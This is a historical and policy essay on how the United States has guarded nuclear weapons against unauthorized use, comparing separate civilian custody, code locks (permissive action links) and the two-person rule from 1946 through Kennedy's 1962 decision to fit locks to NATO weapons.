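# Code locks and separate custody as safeguards against unauthorized nuclear use

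## Who might misuse a nuclear weapon, and the ways to prevent it

Unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon is deliberately firing it without a valid order from the person or body entitled to give one. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and each has to guard against this while keeping the weapons usable in a war. A state can keep its warheads with an organization other than the one that would fire them, fit the weapons with locks that open only with a code, or rely on screened and trained people who must act in pairs. The United States has used all three methods, sometimes for the same weapon.

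A nuclear weapon must work whenever the proper authority orders its use, and it must not detonate under any other circumstances. American insiders call this the always/never rule, according to *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear matters. A measure that serves one half of the rule can undermine the other. In *Use of Nuclear Weapons Authority*, his testimony to a US Senate committee, the political scientist Peter Feaver (2017) gave the example of granting lower commanders, before a war begins, the authority and means to fire. This may upset an enemy's plans for a disarming first strike, but it also lets more people start a nuclear war, and one of them may be confused in the middle of a battle.

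Locks can also prevent authorized use. If a unit needs a code from headquarters and headquarters has been destroyed, the unit cannot use its weapons, and an enemy who knows this has a reason to attack headquarters first. Feaver also described a less obvious problem, the "paradox of control". The more tightly superiors restrict the people below them, the more those people look for work-arounds that let them do their jobs. The superiors may never hear of these work-arounds, which can make misuse easier.

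### Use control and safety

Measures against misuse are technically called use control. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996), a chapter of its weapon safety manual, defines these as measures that leave a properly ordered use possible and "prevent or delay unauthorized use", which covers both halves of the always/never rule. Because the definition includes "delay", a measure can count as use control even if a determined person could eventually defeat it. The department kept the definition when it reissued the manual as the *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014), which explains that to "prevent" an event is to minimize the possibility of it, with no absolute assurance.

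Safety, in the narrow sense, is protection against accidents. The Department of Defense requires that the chance of a premature nuclear detonation stay below one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and below one in a million in any credible accident. Designers meet these limits by enclosing the parts that set off the explosion in a barrier with switches called strong links, which operate only on a particular pattern of electrical pulses. Other parts, called weak links, fail early in a fire or crash, so the weapon becomes inoperable before the barrier fails.

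These protections against accidents would do little to stop a trained person who wants to fire the weapon. The pulse pattern has to be unlike anything lightning or static electricity could produce, but it need not be secret for that purpose. Use control has to work against someone who learns, plans and looks for weak spots, and nobody can put a figure like one in a billion on the chance that such a person will succeed.

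Some devices guard against both accidents and unauthorized use. For example, a sensor can keep a warhead from arming until it detects the acceleration of a real flight. This prevents accidents on the ground and hinders a thief who has the warhead but no missile, though it does not stop a crew that has both.

### Possession, ability and authority

In discussions of nuclear control, people often confuse having a weapon, being able to fire it, and having the right to order its use. *When the world's at stake*, from the defense site War on the Rocks, treats the difference between the ability to fire a weapon and the authority to order its use as key, since ability is physical and authority is legal or political.

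*All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a study of American launch authority for the Federation of American Scientists, cites the historian Richard Rhodes's point that the first American bombs had no locks, so whoever possessed them could detonate them. The authority to use nuclear weapons has shifted separately from the physical ability to use them. In 1959 President Eisenhower approved instructions that let certain commanders authorize nuclear use in response to a major attack if they could not reach him or had no time to. Crews of American missile submarines, by contrast, had some physical ability to launch without word from their superiors, although the authority to order a launch lay elsewhere. They kept that ability until 1997, when the Defense Department finished fitting a coded device to all submarine missiles.

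The president today has the authority to order a nuclear strike but holds neither the weapons nor the codes that unlock them. He carries a card, known as the biscuit, with a code that proves his identity but does not unlock any weapon. After he identifies himself and gives the order, a command center turns it into a short encrypted message for the launch crews. According to Knight-Boyle, this message is reportedly about 150 characters long and includes the strike plan, the launch time, codes that authenticate the order, and codes that unlock the missiles and warheads. The crews check the authentication codes against a sealed card kept in a safe.

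A crew receives an authorization message and an enabling code together. The authorization message is the authenticated order, which gives the crew the right and the duty to fire. The enabling code is the number that opens a lock. Without the code, the crew cannot carry out even a genuine order. A thief who has the code can fire without any right to do so, because the lock opens for anyone who enters the correct number. Whoever stores the enabling codes in peacetime therefore holds part of the ability to use the weapons, regardless of who has legal authority to order their use.

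### Five threats

In the spring of 1962 President Kennedy was considering code locks, then called permissive links, for the American nuclear weapons stationed with NATO forces. His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, reviewed the available equipment and reported on 29 May in a memorandum now in the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962). Wiesner thought the policy choices depended on what the locks were supposed to achieve. He listed four possible objectives, each technically harder than the one before.

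The easiest objective was to safeguard weapons against "an individual psychotic", a deranged person with access to them. Such a person has no helpers and usually works near colleagues. Wiesner thought this objective was already at least partly met, and he expected the locks to add "probably decisive" protection.

The next objective was to meet the legal and political requirements of American control, rather than to stop a particular culprit. American warheads were deployed with allied units in Europe, and the United States had to be able to show that it, not the ally, decided on their use. Wiesner excluded these requirements from his review. They are difficult for an engineer in any case, because a safeguard can be hard to defeat and still fail to convince a legislature or a neighboring state.

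Unauthorized use by American or allied forces "under conditions of high tension or actual military combat" was harder still to prevent. These troops have the weapon, the training and the equipment. An officer who is under attack and out of contact may believe that firing is his duty, and the officer beside him may agree. Wiesner was confident that the locks would deter this. But he noted that any level of command could hold the codes, down to the American custodial officer at the site, and that releasing them to that officer would return the weapons to the readiness and control they had without the locks. The protection a lock gives against troops under stress therefore depends on who holds the codes, and someone may change that decision during the same crisis that makes the troops dangerous.

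The hardest goal was to make a weapon useless to an organized group or foreign power that had seized it by force. The captors could carry the weapon away and try, perhaps with expert help, to make it work without the code. Wiesner told Kennedy that no available equipment could fully prevent this, and that doing so would require further work to develop a weapon that destroyed itself when anyone tried to bypass the lock. Kennedy ordered locks for the NATO weapons eight days later and also asked for that research.

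All four objectives assume that the people at the top can be trusted and that the danger comes from subordinates or outsiders. In a fifth case, the danger comes from the leaders or whoever holds the codes. A lawful leader may order a reckless or deluded strike, or people without lawful authority, such as coup organizers, may gain control of the codes and the offices that issue orders.

The American system offers little physical resistance to a reckless leader. Knight-Boyle writes that the president needs nobody's consent and can give the order even if every adviser in the room objects. The unlocking codes go out with the order. Five two-officer crews jointly control each squadron of 50 land-based missiles. The missiles launch if two crews turn their keys, so six of the ten officers could refuse without stopping the launch. Such a strike technically falls outside use control, because the order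 comes from the proper authority and the use is therefore authorized.

The remaining safeguard is how people behave. General Robert Kehler, a former head of US Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that if a president called without warning to demand a strike, officers would ask what was happening and why, and that military personnel must refuse an illegal order. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) is less reassuring, emphasizing that a president may seek advice but the military advisers must then transmit and carry out the order. The two accounts are compatible, but together they mean that much depends on one officer's judgment of what is legal, perhaps made within minutes.

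The danger that a president might misuse nuclear weapons comes partly from an earlier safeguard. In the 1940s, President Truman reserved for himself the decision to use them, in order to restrain the military. Concentrating authority in one person reduces the danger from a disobedient commander but increases the danger from a bad leader. Dumbacher's *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, notes that past American reforms were meant to stop rogue commanders and mistakes, while current proposals concern an unwise first strike by the president.

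### Three methods

Separate custody means keeping warheads, or a part they need, with an organization other than the one that would fire them. The Department of Defense defines custody as responsibility for controlling a weapon, its movement and access to it. The department's 1996 chapter lists, as one use control measure, removing critical components and storing them securely elsewhere until an authorizing message arrives. Storage in another building is weaker than custody by another organization, though, if the same commander has access to both buildings. NATO uses the stronger form. An allied unit has the aircraft and an American custodial unit has the bomb. Each unit receives orders through its own chain of command, and the Americans hand over the weapon only when a valid order has arrived through both. This method takes time, and it works poorly with mated warheads, those already fitted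 to a missile or loaded on an aircraft, because the custodian has much less to withhold.

A code lock leaves the weapon with the people who would fire it but withholds the code they need to use it. Fred Iklé (1958) proposed locks on the weapons themselves in *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation*, a memorandum for the research organization RAND. In the American arsenal, a permissive action link, or PAL, is a lock built into or attached to the weapon, which cannot be armed until someone enters the right code. A launch lock is a coded device on the missile, aircraft or launch system. The Defense Department's 1996 chapter gives the example of the Positive Enable System, which requires a code to launch an intercontinental missile. A thief who takes the warhead off the missile leaves the launch lock behind, but a PAL stays with the weapon. Some weapons also have a tamper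 response, which disables them when someone tries to force a way in. Every lock needs an arrangement for storing and sending codes, which is why Feaver ranked the rules about who has the codes above the hardware, and the reliability of the people who enforce those rules above both.

Under the two-person rule, no one may be alone with a weapon or carry out a critical step without a second qualified person. The Department of Energy's *Two-Person Concept (TPC)* states that the aim is to deny any lone individual unrestricted access. The Department of Defense requires at least two authorized people to attend any operation with a weapon, unless a specific safety rule provides otherwise. They must be able to detect an incorrect or unauthorized procedure in the task, so a guard who does not understand the work does not qualify. Unlike safeguards that rely on a withheld code or a distant custodian,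 the rule still functions in a unit that has lost contact with its superiors, because it requires no code from outside. Its weakness is that two people can agree to misuse a weapon together, so states that depend on the rule have to be careful about whom they admit to the work.

Each method looks strong against some of the five threats and doubtful against others, and the doubts take a different form in each case.

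| Threat | Separate custody | Code lock | Two-person rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A deranged individual | Can one person reach both the warhead and the means of firing it? | Does anyone at the site know the code? | Will the second person notice in time and step in? |
| Legal and political requirements of control | Does the custodian answer to a separate chain of command? | Who issues the code, and can outsiders be confident of that? | Do both people answer to the state that owns the weapon? |
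| One's own or allied troops under stress | Do the warheads stay apart once a crisis begins? | Has headquarters already released the code? | What happens if both people want to fire? |
| Seizure by a group or a foreign power | Can the custodian's guards hold out or move the warheads? | Can the captors bypass the lock before anyone recovers the weapon? | Is anything left of the rule once the crew has gone? |
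| Leaders or code holders who are the danger | Would the custodian refuse to hand over the warheads? | Could anyone withhold the code from them? | Would enough crews refuse an order that looks valid? |

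## The case for keeping warheads with a separate agency

If one organization stores the warheads and another operates the bombers and missiles, a bomber squadron that disobeys orders has no warheads to use. To get one, someone in the squadron would have to ask a person in the storage organization to join in a serious crime, without knowing whether that person would agree or report it. Technical skill would not help the squadron, because there is no code to steal and a bomb without its plutonium or uranium cannot produce a nuclear explosion.

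Under separate custody, people from two organizations must agree before they can misuse a weapon. The two members of a launch crew must also agree, but they serve in the same unit under the same commander and hear the same rumors in a crisis, so whatever convinces one of them to fire may convince the other. The staff of a separate agency have different superiors and other sources of news. Their agency may also compete with the military for money and influence. If so, it gains by exposing a military violation, and therefore has a reason to refuse an improper request and report it, even if its staff are no more conscientious than the officers who made the request.

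The Soviet Union and India have also kept warheads apart from the forces that would fire them. The United States began doing so in 1947, when a civilian agency took over the bombs, and had largely stopped by 1961.

### Civilian custody

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, after rejecting a bill that would have let serving officers help run it. Five civilians headed the commission, which developed, made and had custody of the bombs. The president could order it to hand weapons over to the military whenever he judged that national defense required it. The military dealt with the commission through a liaison committee. A joint military organization, the Armed Forces Special Weapons Project, trained bomb-assembly teams and guarded the weapons.

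In 1946, people feared that a military program would start an unreflective arms race, bypass democracy and create an unpleasant atmosphere for scientists, according to Alex Wellerstein's *The Custody Dispute Over the Bomb* (2012). Unauthorized use was not the main worry, but President Truman did think about disobedient officers. In July 1948 he told his defense secretary, James Forrestal, that he did not want "some dashing lieutenant-colonel" choosing the moment to drop a bomb, as Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues (1975) recount in *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972*.

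On 21 July, four weeks into the Soviet blockade of Berlin, Forrestal asked Truman at the White House to give the military custody of the bombs. *The Most Awful Responsibility* (Wellerstein, 2025) lists Forrestal's four arguments. He argued that divided control could cause confusion and delay in a surprise attack, and that soldiers needed to handle a weapon regularly to use it well. He also argued that the military could store the bombs where it would need them, and that its experience would help the designers.

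General Kenneth Nichols, who headed the special weapons project, had already argued for a single chain of command. In a memorandum quoted in the Defense Department's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), he wrote that where two masters control one function, "there is room for failure to act on an essential matter". His objection is a serious one in a war, but anyone trying to prevent misuse wants an arrangement in which one organization cannot act alone.

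David Lilienthal, the commission's first chairman, had technical reasons for refusing to give the military custody of the bombs. The early bombs were complicated and needed regular inspection and testing, and Norris Bradbury, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, did not believe the military could do this well. But according to Lilienthal's notes, *Meeting with the President July 21 1948*, he told Truman that the technical matters did not decide the question, which he considered a matter of broad policy for the president. Forrestal's diary entry, *Meeting at the White House* (1948), summarizes Lilienthal's argument that the bomb was more than another weapon, that it had wide diplomatic implications, and that the 1946 law touched on the president's constitutional position.

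As Wellerstein reads them, Lilienthal's journals show two further motives. Lilienthal thought the military was far too eager to use atomic bombs, and he wanted to protect the commission's independence. The second motive is bureaucratic self-interest, but a safeguard based on rival agencies depends on such self-interest.

Truman told the meeting that the bomb "isn't a military weapon", because it killed women, children and unarmed people. Two days later he refused Forrestal's request, and on 24 July Truman (1948) publicly described custody of atomic weapons as a proper function of the civil authorities. Forrestal's diary suggests that Truman also had a less principled motive. Truman told him that the coming election had influenced the decision and that they could reconsider it afterwards. Quarrels between the armed services also weakened Forrestal's case. James Webb, Truman's budget director,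 told Lilienthal that handing the bombs to "these competing, jealous, insubordinate Services" was "a terrible prospect".

### Removable cores

The bombs of this period came in two parts, a capsule of fissile material and a much larger assembly of explosives and electrical equipment. A crew had to insert the capsule into the assembly before use, and some later bombs, such as the Mark 5, allowed them to do this in flight. A custodian could therefore release the assembly to an air base and withhold only the capsule.

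The capsule made separate custody practical, but also easy to give up in stages, because each side could settle for custody of part of a bomb. Wainstein and colleagues call this feature the key to how the dispute was eventually resolved.

The commission made the first concession in March 1950, when it proposed giving the military custody of the non-nuclear assemblies. In June Truman approved the transfer of 90 of them for training. After the Korean War began, the military moved 89 sets to Britain, while the commission kept the capsules in the United States and planned to send them by air. The separation was still effective at this point, because nobody in Britain could have produced a nuclear explosion without the capsules.

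That changed on 6 April 1951, when Truman authorized the transfer of nine complete bombs, which the Air Force later moved to Guam. Gordon Dean, who had succeeded Lilienthal, had somehow found out that the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted the bombs. He telephoned the White House and learned that Truman had already decided. As the theory of rival agencies predicts, Dean noticed a military request and raised it with the president, but the request was lawful and he could not block it. A paper prepared by the commission in 1961, and forwarded by the White House aide Sam Belk in the *Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15*, quotes Dean's view that the transfer ended the commission's "civilian responsibility over a portion of our war reserve".

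In September 1952 Truman approved general terms for dividing the stockpile. The military would have custody of all weapons overseas, and of as many at home as it needed for "operational flexibility and military readiness", which set no upper limit. Wellerstein and Kelly point out in their notes on these terms, *Agreed Concepts Regarding Atomic Weapons* (2018), that possession did not bring authority to use the weapons, and that this authority remained with the president. But the terms gave the military more physical ability to use the weapons.

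Each transfer also became a reason for another. Assemblies overseas were useless unless capsules were close by, so in June 1953 President Eisenhower let the military have one capsule for every assembly on Guam and the aircraft carriers, where the United States needed no other country's consent.

### Custody by yield and by proxy

In late 1954 Eisenhower approved a plan to spread weapons among air bases at home as well as overseas. Lewis Strauss, the commission's chairman, first suggested that the commission keep custody of the dispersed weapons, but the commission then agreed to give them up, resisting only over thermonuclear weapons. In August 1955 Eisenhower decided that the commission would keep custody of dispersed weapons of more than 600 kilotons, roughly forty times the power of the Hiroshima bomb, and the military would have the rest. This kept the most destructive weapons under civilian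 control, but a weapon's power has little to do with the danger of unauthorized use, since a frightened commander may be most tempted to use a small weapon near a front line.

Commission custodians now lived on military bases. Under procedures agreed in September 1955, they kept the capsules for the large weapons in buildings or compartments that the commission controlled, and nobody could insert a capsule unless a custodian approved and was present. In principle, this was strong separate custody, even with the weapons close to the aircraft. The military disliked it at once. Charles Wilson, the defense secretary, complained in April 1956 that crews had to insert the capsule before loading a large weapon onto an aircraft. If a base had to evacuate its bombers before the president released the capsules, the bombers would leave with incomplete weapons and have to land again before they could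 attack. Wilson also thought that a civilian custodian on a warship, however well disguised, might reveal to an enemy what the ship carried.

Wilson proposed that military commanders act as the commission's agents, arguing that they would obey its rules as faithfully as civilians. The commission's concerted resistance ended in the spring of 1956, according to its 1961 paper, and in June it accepted officers as its custodians on ships and during transport. In February 1957 Eisenhower extended the practice to all dispersed sites. Even if Wilson was right about the officers' obedience, the commission's representative now belonged to the same armed forces as the people he was supposed to restrain, so misuse no longer required the help of a second organization.

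That spring the Atomic Energy Commission and the Department of Defense also agreed on how weapons still in civilian hands would be transferred if war broke out. Under their *Memorandum of Understanding for the Transfer of Atomic Weapons* (1956), custody would pass automatically in a "Defense Emergency". Any of seven senior commanders could declare one after confirming a major attack, and the head of continental air defense could do so by issuing an air raid warning. The local commander then had to give the custodian a signed certificate, which had to include a code word unless the emergency was based on an air defense warning. The custodian then had to release every finished weapon immediately.

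A custodian under these rules had no discretion. He compared a word on a certificate with the word he had been given and opened the store if they matched, much as a code lock does. The head of Strategic Air Command, the Air Force's nuclear bomber force, was one of the seven commanders who could trigger a release, so the user of the weapons could also get them released. A revision in 1960 reserved the transfer order for the Joint Chiefs or higher authority, but by then few weapons were left to transfer.

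Wainstein and colleagues give the number of nuclear weapons that each side held:

| Year | Atomic Energy Commission | Department of Defense | Commission's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 13 | 0 | 100% |
| 1951 | 429 | 9 | 98% |
| 1953 | 1,152 | 9 | 99% |
| 1955 | 1,499 | 781 | 66% |
| 1957 | 3,578 | 2,250 | 61% |
| 1959 | 3,968 | 8,337 | 32% |

The commission had more than three times as many weapons in 1959 as in 1953, but its share of the fast-growing stockpile fell because about three quarters of the net increase went to the military. In February 1959 Eisenhower ended the division of custody by yield and gave the military custody of all dispersed weapons. The stockpile grew from about 1,000 weapons at the start of his presidency to about 18,000 by 1961, when the commission had less than 10 percent of them.

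### Whether sealed weapons made separation impossible

In the later 1950s, designers began sealing the fissile material permanently inside the weapon, so there was no longer a separate capsule to withhold. Wellerstein lists this as one cause of the move away from civilian custody, along with the growing Soviet threat and the commission's fading interest in custody. But he adds that designers could have accommodated civilian custody if it had been the main concern.

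The order of events supports him. The military received its first complete bombs in 1951, received its first large allotment of capsules in 1953 and became custodian in 1956, mostly while weapons still had removable cores, so sealed weapons cannot explain those decisions. The need for speed and dispersal explains more of them. By 1953 the Soviet Union had atomic bombs and aircraft to deliver them, and American commanders planned to use most of their weapons in the first few days of a war. Lilienthal had conceded as early as June 1948 that his commission could not maintain custody at military bases overseas. Once weapons went overseas in large numbers, his concession applied to much of the stockpile.

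Some sealed weapons also had a removable arming plug, without which they would not detonate. For short-range rockets such as the Honest John, which American allies in Europe operated, an American custodian kept the plug until an authenticated order arrived. For the Nike Hercules, an air defense missile that had to be ready on its launcher, the custodians kept the plug and the motor igniters and controlled the firing console. The United States also separated custody at its own bases. According to the Defense Department's custody history, National Guard units manned more than half of the active air defense sites in the continental United States in January 1969, and a separate detachment at each site controlled access to the plug. The Guardsmen could not legally have custody because they were not Defense Department employees.

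Designers could therefore have kept some separation for many sealed weapons, and did so where the law or an alliance required it. But the Department of Defense maintained that removing a vital part from the Thor and Jupiter missiles would slow their launch too much and might make them less safe. A plug is also a weaker safeguard than a missing core, because a skilled technician might make a substitute plug but could not make plutonium. And another agency would have had to guard the plugs at hundreds of sites. Wellerstein's point holds for what was technically possible, but separation would have had considerable drawbacks, and by the late 1950s hardly anyone in the government wanted to accept them.

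### Delay and exposed storage sites

Separate custody was slow. In 1948 and 1949 the Air Force's one atomic bomb group would have needed five or six days to leave its base, collect bombs from a commission site and fly to a forward base to begin its attacks, according to a former operations director cited in *Strategic Air Warfare* (Kohn and Harahan, 1988). Most of that time went on flying and loading, which military custody would not have shortened unless the military also moved the bombs closer.

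In 1953 the commission estimated that a transfer order would reach a storage site only twelve minutes after the president's decision. Roger Kyes, the deputy defense secretary, replied that this assumed ideal conditions, since officials would have to reach many people at scattered places in an emergency. A practice alert in June 1955 supported his objection when both authorization and notification were seriously delayed. These delays led to the automatic transfer rules, which saved time by removing the custodian's judgment.

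A state can accept some delay if enough of its weapons and commanders would survive an attack for it to respond hours or days later. The delay may even help by giving superiors time to discover an improper request. But if a state expects to lose its bombers on the ground, the same delay could leave it unable to retaliate. American planners increasingly believed the United States was in this situation.

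An enemy could also disarm the bombers by destroying a few central storage sites, without hitting a single aircraft. In 1955 the Joint Chiefs argued that spreading the weapons out would make the stockpile much harder to destroy. Defenders of separate custody can answer that the custodians could have moved with the weapons, as they did that year. But this means stationing small detachments of custodians on military bases. The commission's custodians depended largely on military communications even to reach their own agency, so a base commander who wanted to act improperly might have been able to cut them off. Moving custodians closer to the bombers saves time and makes the stockpile less vulnerable to an attack on central stores, but it also takes away some of the independence that makes custodians useful.

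### Custodians who are separate only on paper

Civilian custody was weaker than it looked even before the transfers began. Around 1950, the commission had eleven employees at Site Baker, a permanent storage site, while the military had about 500 personnel there, including two bomb-assembly teams of 77 men each and about 200 security personnel. The military personnel inspected and maintained the weapons under the commission's supervision, and the commission had no plan for doing the work without them. In March 1951 its chairman told the military liaison committee that the concept of civilian custody was empty because the military already did so much of the work.

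Eleven federal officials could not have stopped 500 soldiers from taking the bombs, but they could have made a seizure visible. The soldiers would have had to overpower the officials or persuade them to cooperate, and any official who refused might have alerted Washington. In *Transfer of Custody of Atomic Weapons*, a 1953 statement, the Department of Defense argued that divided custody let people with no need for the information learn about war plans and preparations for a counterattack. This was a security problem for the military, but an advantage for anyone relying on a second agency to detect misuse, because custodians who knew about military preparations had more to report.

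The most damaging evidence against the arrangement comes from General Curtis LeMay, who led Strategic Air Command from 1948. In an interview in *Strategic Air Warfare*, LeMay recalled worrying that his troops guarded the bombs while the commission owned them. He sent someone to talk to the man who had the key. LeMay intended to take the bombs and load them onto his aircraft if Washington had been destroyed, and he "got no static from this man". He said they "had an understanding" but that he never had to use it. Asked whether he would have released the bombs without orders, he said he would have if the country were under attack and he could get no orders.

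LeMay was recalling this in old age, and neither he nor a colleague at the interview could name the custodian. If the account is accurate, a private conversation was enough to obtain the second organization's cooperation in advance. LeMay described an emergency in which taking the bombs seemed reasonable, and the custodian apparently agreed, so LeMay did not have to bribe anyone or invent a plot. Rivalry between their organizations offered little protection in that case, because both men feared the same attack and the destruction of Washington would have left the custodian with few superiors to report to.

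## The case for putting a code lock in the agency's place

A custodian protects a weapon by controlling access to it, which gets harder as weapons spread to more bases and stand ready on aircraft. A code lock prevents a bomb from detonating without a number that headquarters keeps. The bomb can then hang under an aircraft beside a runway, among people whom headquarters does not fully trust, and headquarters still decides whether to use it. Preventing unauthorized use then depends much less on who guards the weapon. Advocates of locks hoped that a government could have dispersed, ready weapons without giving up central control.

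Marvin Stern, a research official in the Department of Defense, made an early version of this case in March 1961. He proposed an "interlock", a mechanical or electronic device that would prevent a weapon from being triggered until someone with the key released it. John Pender, a State Department lawyer, assessed the proposal that July in the department's *Atomic Stockpiles* (1961). He thought an electronic interlock that worked independently of the existing military communications might eventually let the president himself control the final arming of the weapons. He expected this to appeal to people who worried about civilian control of the military. With an electronic lock, a civilian in Washington could withhold the weapons without having anyone at the site.

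But Stern thought an electronic interlock was still some years away. A mechanical one was available, or nearly so. Pender believed the mechanical lock would reduce or remove the danger of allied troops firing a seized weapon, but would do little to stop an American commander from firing too early, presumably because the Americans at the base would have the key.

### The inspection of NATO bases

In 1958 the Defense Department asked Congress for more freedom to share nuclear equipment with allies. Its officials assured the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the nuclear program for Congress, that Americans would keep the nuclear part of each weapon until the president released it. Within two years the committee's staff doubted this. In *The JCAE and The Civilian Control of Atomic Energy*, James Ramey wrote that "fictions" had developed between the Atomic Energy Commission and the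 Defense Department over custody, and asked whether they now covered weapons stationed with allies. His main example was the "two-key" missile, an allied missile with an American warhead, which took both an American and an allied officer to launch. Ramey thought this gave the United States joint custody at most.

An outline for a staff study, dated 15 November 1960 and filed with Ramey's paper, listed several ways to resolve the problem, but a lock was not among them. The options ranged from returning to separate American possession of the warheads to handing the weapons over to individual allies.

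That November and December, a subcommittee led by Representative Chet Holifield visited fifteen nuclear installations in eight countries, from Britain to Turkey. Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, went as a consultant. He had filmed the bombing of Hiroshima from an accompanying plane and later became the laboratory's third director. Garwin (2015), in *Harold M. Agnew*, credits him with leadership in the safety and use control of nuclear weapons.

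At one air base Agnew saw German fighter-bombers armed with American nuclear weapons, which the German pilots virtually controlled. As he recalled years later, in an account retold by Gizmodo, he asked the young American soldier guarding the weapons what he would do if the pilots ran out to take off and nobody had told him it was all right. The soldier was unsure, and Agnew advised him to shoot at the weapons "and don't worry about it".

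Agnew then suggested that the subcommittee consider an electronic device with a master control in American hands. Iklé had already proposed such locks, but Agnew put the idea to legislators who had just seen the problem. In September 1962, Holifield described the suggestion to General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, in a closed session of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962). Holifield said the device was meant to guard against seizure of the weapons or a "Colonel's Revolt".

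Holifield complained that the United States had "technical custody" of the weapons but very little real custody. He feared espionage and sabotage in countries with unstable governments or strong Communist infiltration. He was particularly worried about France, where there had recently been an attempt on President de Gaulle's life. He wondered who would control the country, and any nuclear weapons there, if the next attempt succeeded. He also recalled a base that relied on commercial and local telephone lines to reach NATO's commander in Paris.

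### How custody worked at the bases

A later survey by the executive branch confirmed much of the committee's complaint. In April 1962, Defense Department and Atomic Energy Commission officials visited ten facilities with a State Department observer, who recorded the arrangements in *Operation of NATO Stockpile Program* (1962).

Jupiter missiles stood upright in groups of three with their warheads attached, ready to launch within fifteen minutes. An American officer in the control van wore the keys needed to prepare them for firing. But the Americans could not reach the warheads, even to remove or destroy them, unless the host country's crew helped lower the missiles. The observer called American custody of the Jupiter warheads "essentially symbolic".

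At a German air base, one American with a pistol stood by each loaded aircraft, almost beside a German guard with a machine pistol. The American's orders allowed him to use his pistol only to defend his life or if the Germans asked him to, so he could not have followed Agnew's advice without disobeying his orders. The planners of the two-person rule had expected two Americans to watch each other, but in practice a German guard watched the American.

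The observer concluded that allied forces could "easily help themselves" to the mated weapons and that the United States had no effective plan to stop them. The Army's arrangements were much stronger. Separate custody still worked for its Honest John and howitzer warheads because they were stored apart from the launchers, in fenced areas where American guards could use their weapons to keep people out. At the Jupiter sites, by contrast, the observer found American safeguards against use "the weakest where the danger is the greatest".

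These findings support a narrower case for locks, which is that they add the most protection to mated weapons and less to warheads in well-guarded stores. The United States could also have restored custody by taking the warheads off the aircraft and missiles, but it would have given up the short reaction times for which it had mated them.

### Kennedy's five options

The United States sent no substantial number of nuclear weapons to Europe between Kennedy's inauguration in January 1961 and the spring of 1962, while it studied custody and control. The Defense Department then proposed adding about 1,000 warheads for allied forces to the roughly 500 already there. *White House Briefing for Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* (1962), the record of a meeting on 1 May, shows that Kennedy agreed to the proposal on several conditions, one of which was that installing locks be given top priority, beginning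 with the Jupiter missiles.

In theory, locks should come before dispersal because they make it safe, but Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defense secretary, told the committee that the new warheads would go to Europe before the locks were ready. He explained that the United States had already sold its allies the aircraft and missiles and now had to supply the warheads, and he admitted that this order of events was backwards. Senator Henry Jackson thought the dispersal amounted to nuclear proliferation. The prospect of locks helped to justify sending the weapons, but until the locks were ready, the weapons would depend on the custodial arrangements that the committee had criticized.

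Four weeks later Wiesner, the science adviser, gave Kennedy five options for a crash program. The table lists the estimates in Wiesner's White House memorandum.

| Option | Weapons that would get locks | Completion | Total cost | Cost in fiscal 1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Jupiter warheads in Italy and Turkey, and bombs for allied aircraft on quick reaction alert | June 1963 | $2.9 million | $2.9 million |
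| II | All weapons for allied NATO forces, except those for British systems based in Britain | October 1963 | $8.1 million | $7.8 million |
| III | All weapons for allied NATO forces | December 1963 | $10.2 million | $8.7 million |
| IV | Option III, plus weapons for American forces committed to NATO, except those on American systems in Britain | March 1964 | $15.2 million | $10.7 million |
| V | Option IV, plus American weapons in Britain and for naval attack aircraft on carriers in European waters | August 1964 | $23.4 million | $10.7 million |

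Kennedy chose option V on 6 June 1962, in National Security Action Memorandum 160. The narrower option III would have covered every weapon assigned to allied forces. The extra $13.2 million for option V, more than half of its total cost, was all for weapons in American hands.

This suggests that Kennedy also wanted tighter control over American commanders, but he may have had a diplomatic reason. Holifield told Lemnitzer that officials in the White House, the Defense Department and the State Department wanted to treat all NATO forces alike. When the government barred two-stage weapons, the more powerful thermonuclear type, from allied alert aircraft, it removed them from American ones as well. If the United States had put locks only on allied weapons, it would have made its distrust of the allies plain.

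Wiesner's memorandum proposed two types of equipment. Bombs and the warheads of longer-range missiles would get an electromechanical lock that needed a preset number. As an interim measure, bombs that would be hard to refit would get a mechanical combination lock covering the socket for an arming plug. Honest John and Nike Hercules missiles and eight-inch artillery shells would have the same arrangement. Their plugs would be stored in safes that could destroy the contents. For these weapons, the new program combined a code lock with the older method of withholding a part. The plan specified no equipment for the Davy Crockett, a battlefield missile so small that fitting a lock was particularly difficult.

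The first locks were therefore cruder than the master control Agnew had suggested. Steven Bellovin describes them in *The Prehistory of Public Key Cryptography* as five-digit mechanical combination locks. Agnew had proposed a lock to guard against seizure, but Wiesner had admitted that the equipment could not fully deal with that danger, so the program only partly protected against what the committee feared most. Wiesner still thought the program worthwhile because the equipment was reasonably effective and cost relatively little.

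### The Joint Chiefs' defense of the existing system

The Joint Chiefs had answered Stern's proposal in the spring of 1961, about two months after he made it. Pender's memorandum for the State Department quotes their argument that "no single device can be expected to increase both safety and readiness". They described the weapons as adequately safe within the limits of operational requirements and saw no need for changes. They were also suspicious of anything that might let someone bypass the established chain of command.

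Pender thought the argument about safety and readiness assumed its own conclusion. Whether it holds depends on what one compares a locked weapon with. A locked bomb on an alert aircraft is harder to use at short notice than an unlocked one, so the Joint Chiefs were right about that comparison. But the main alternative for anyone worried about custody was to put the bomb back in a guarded store. A locked bomb on the aircraft is more ready than a bomb in storage and safer from misuse than an unlocked one.

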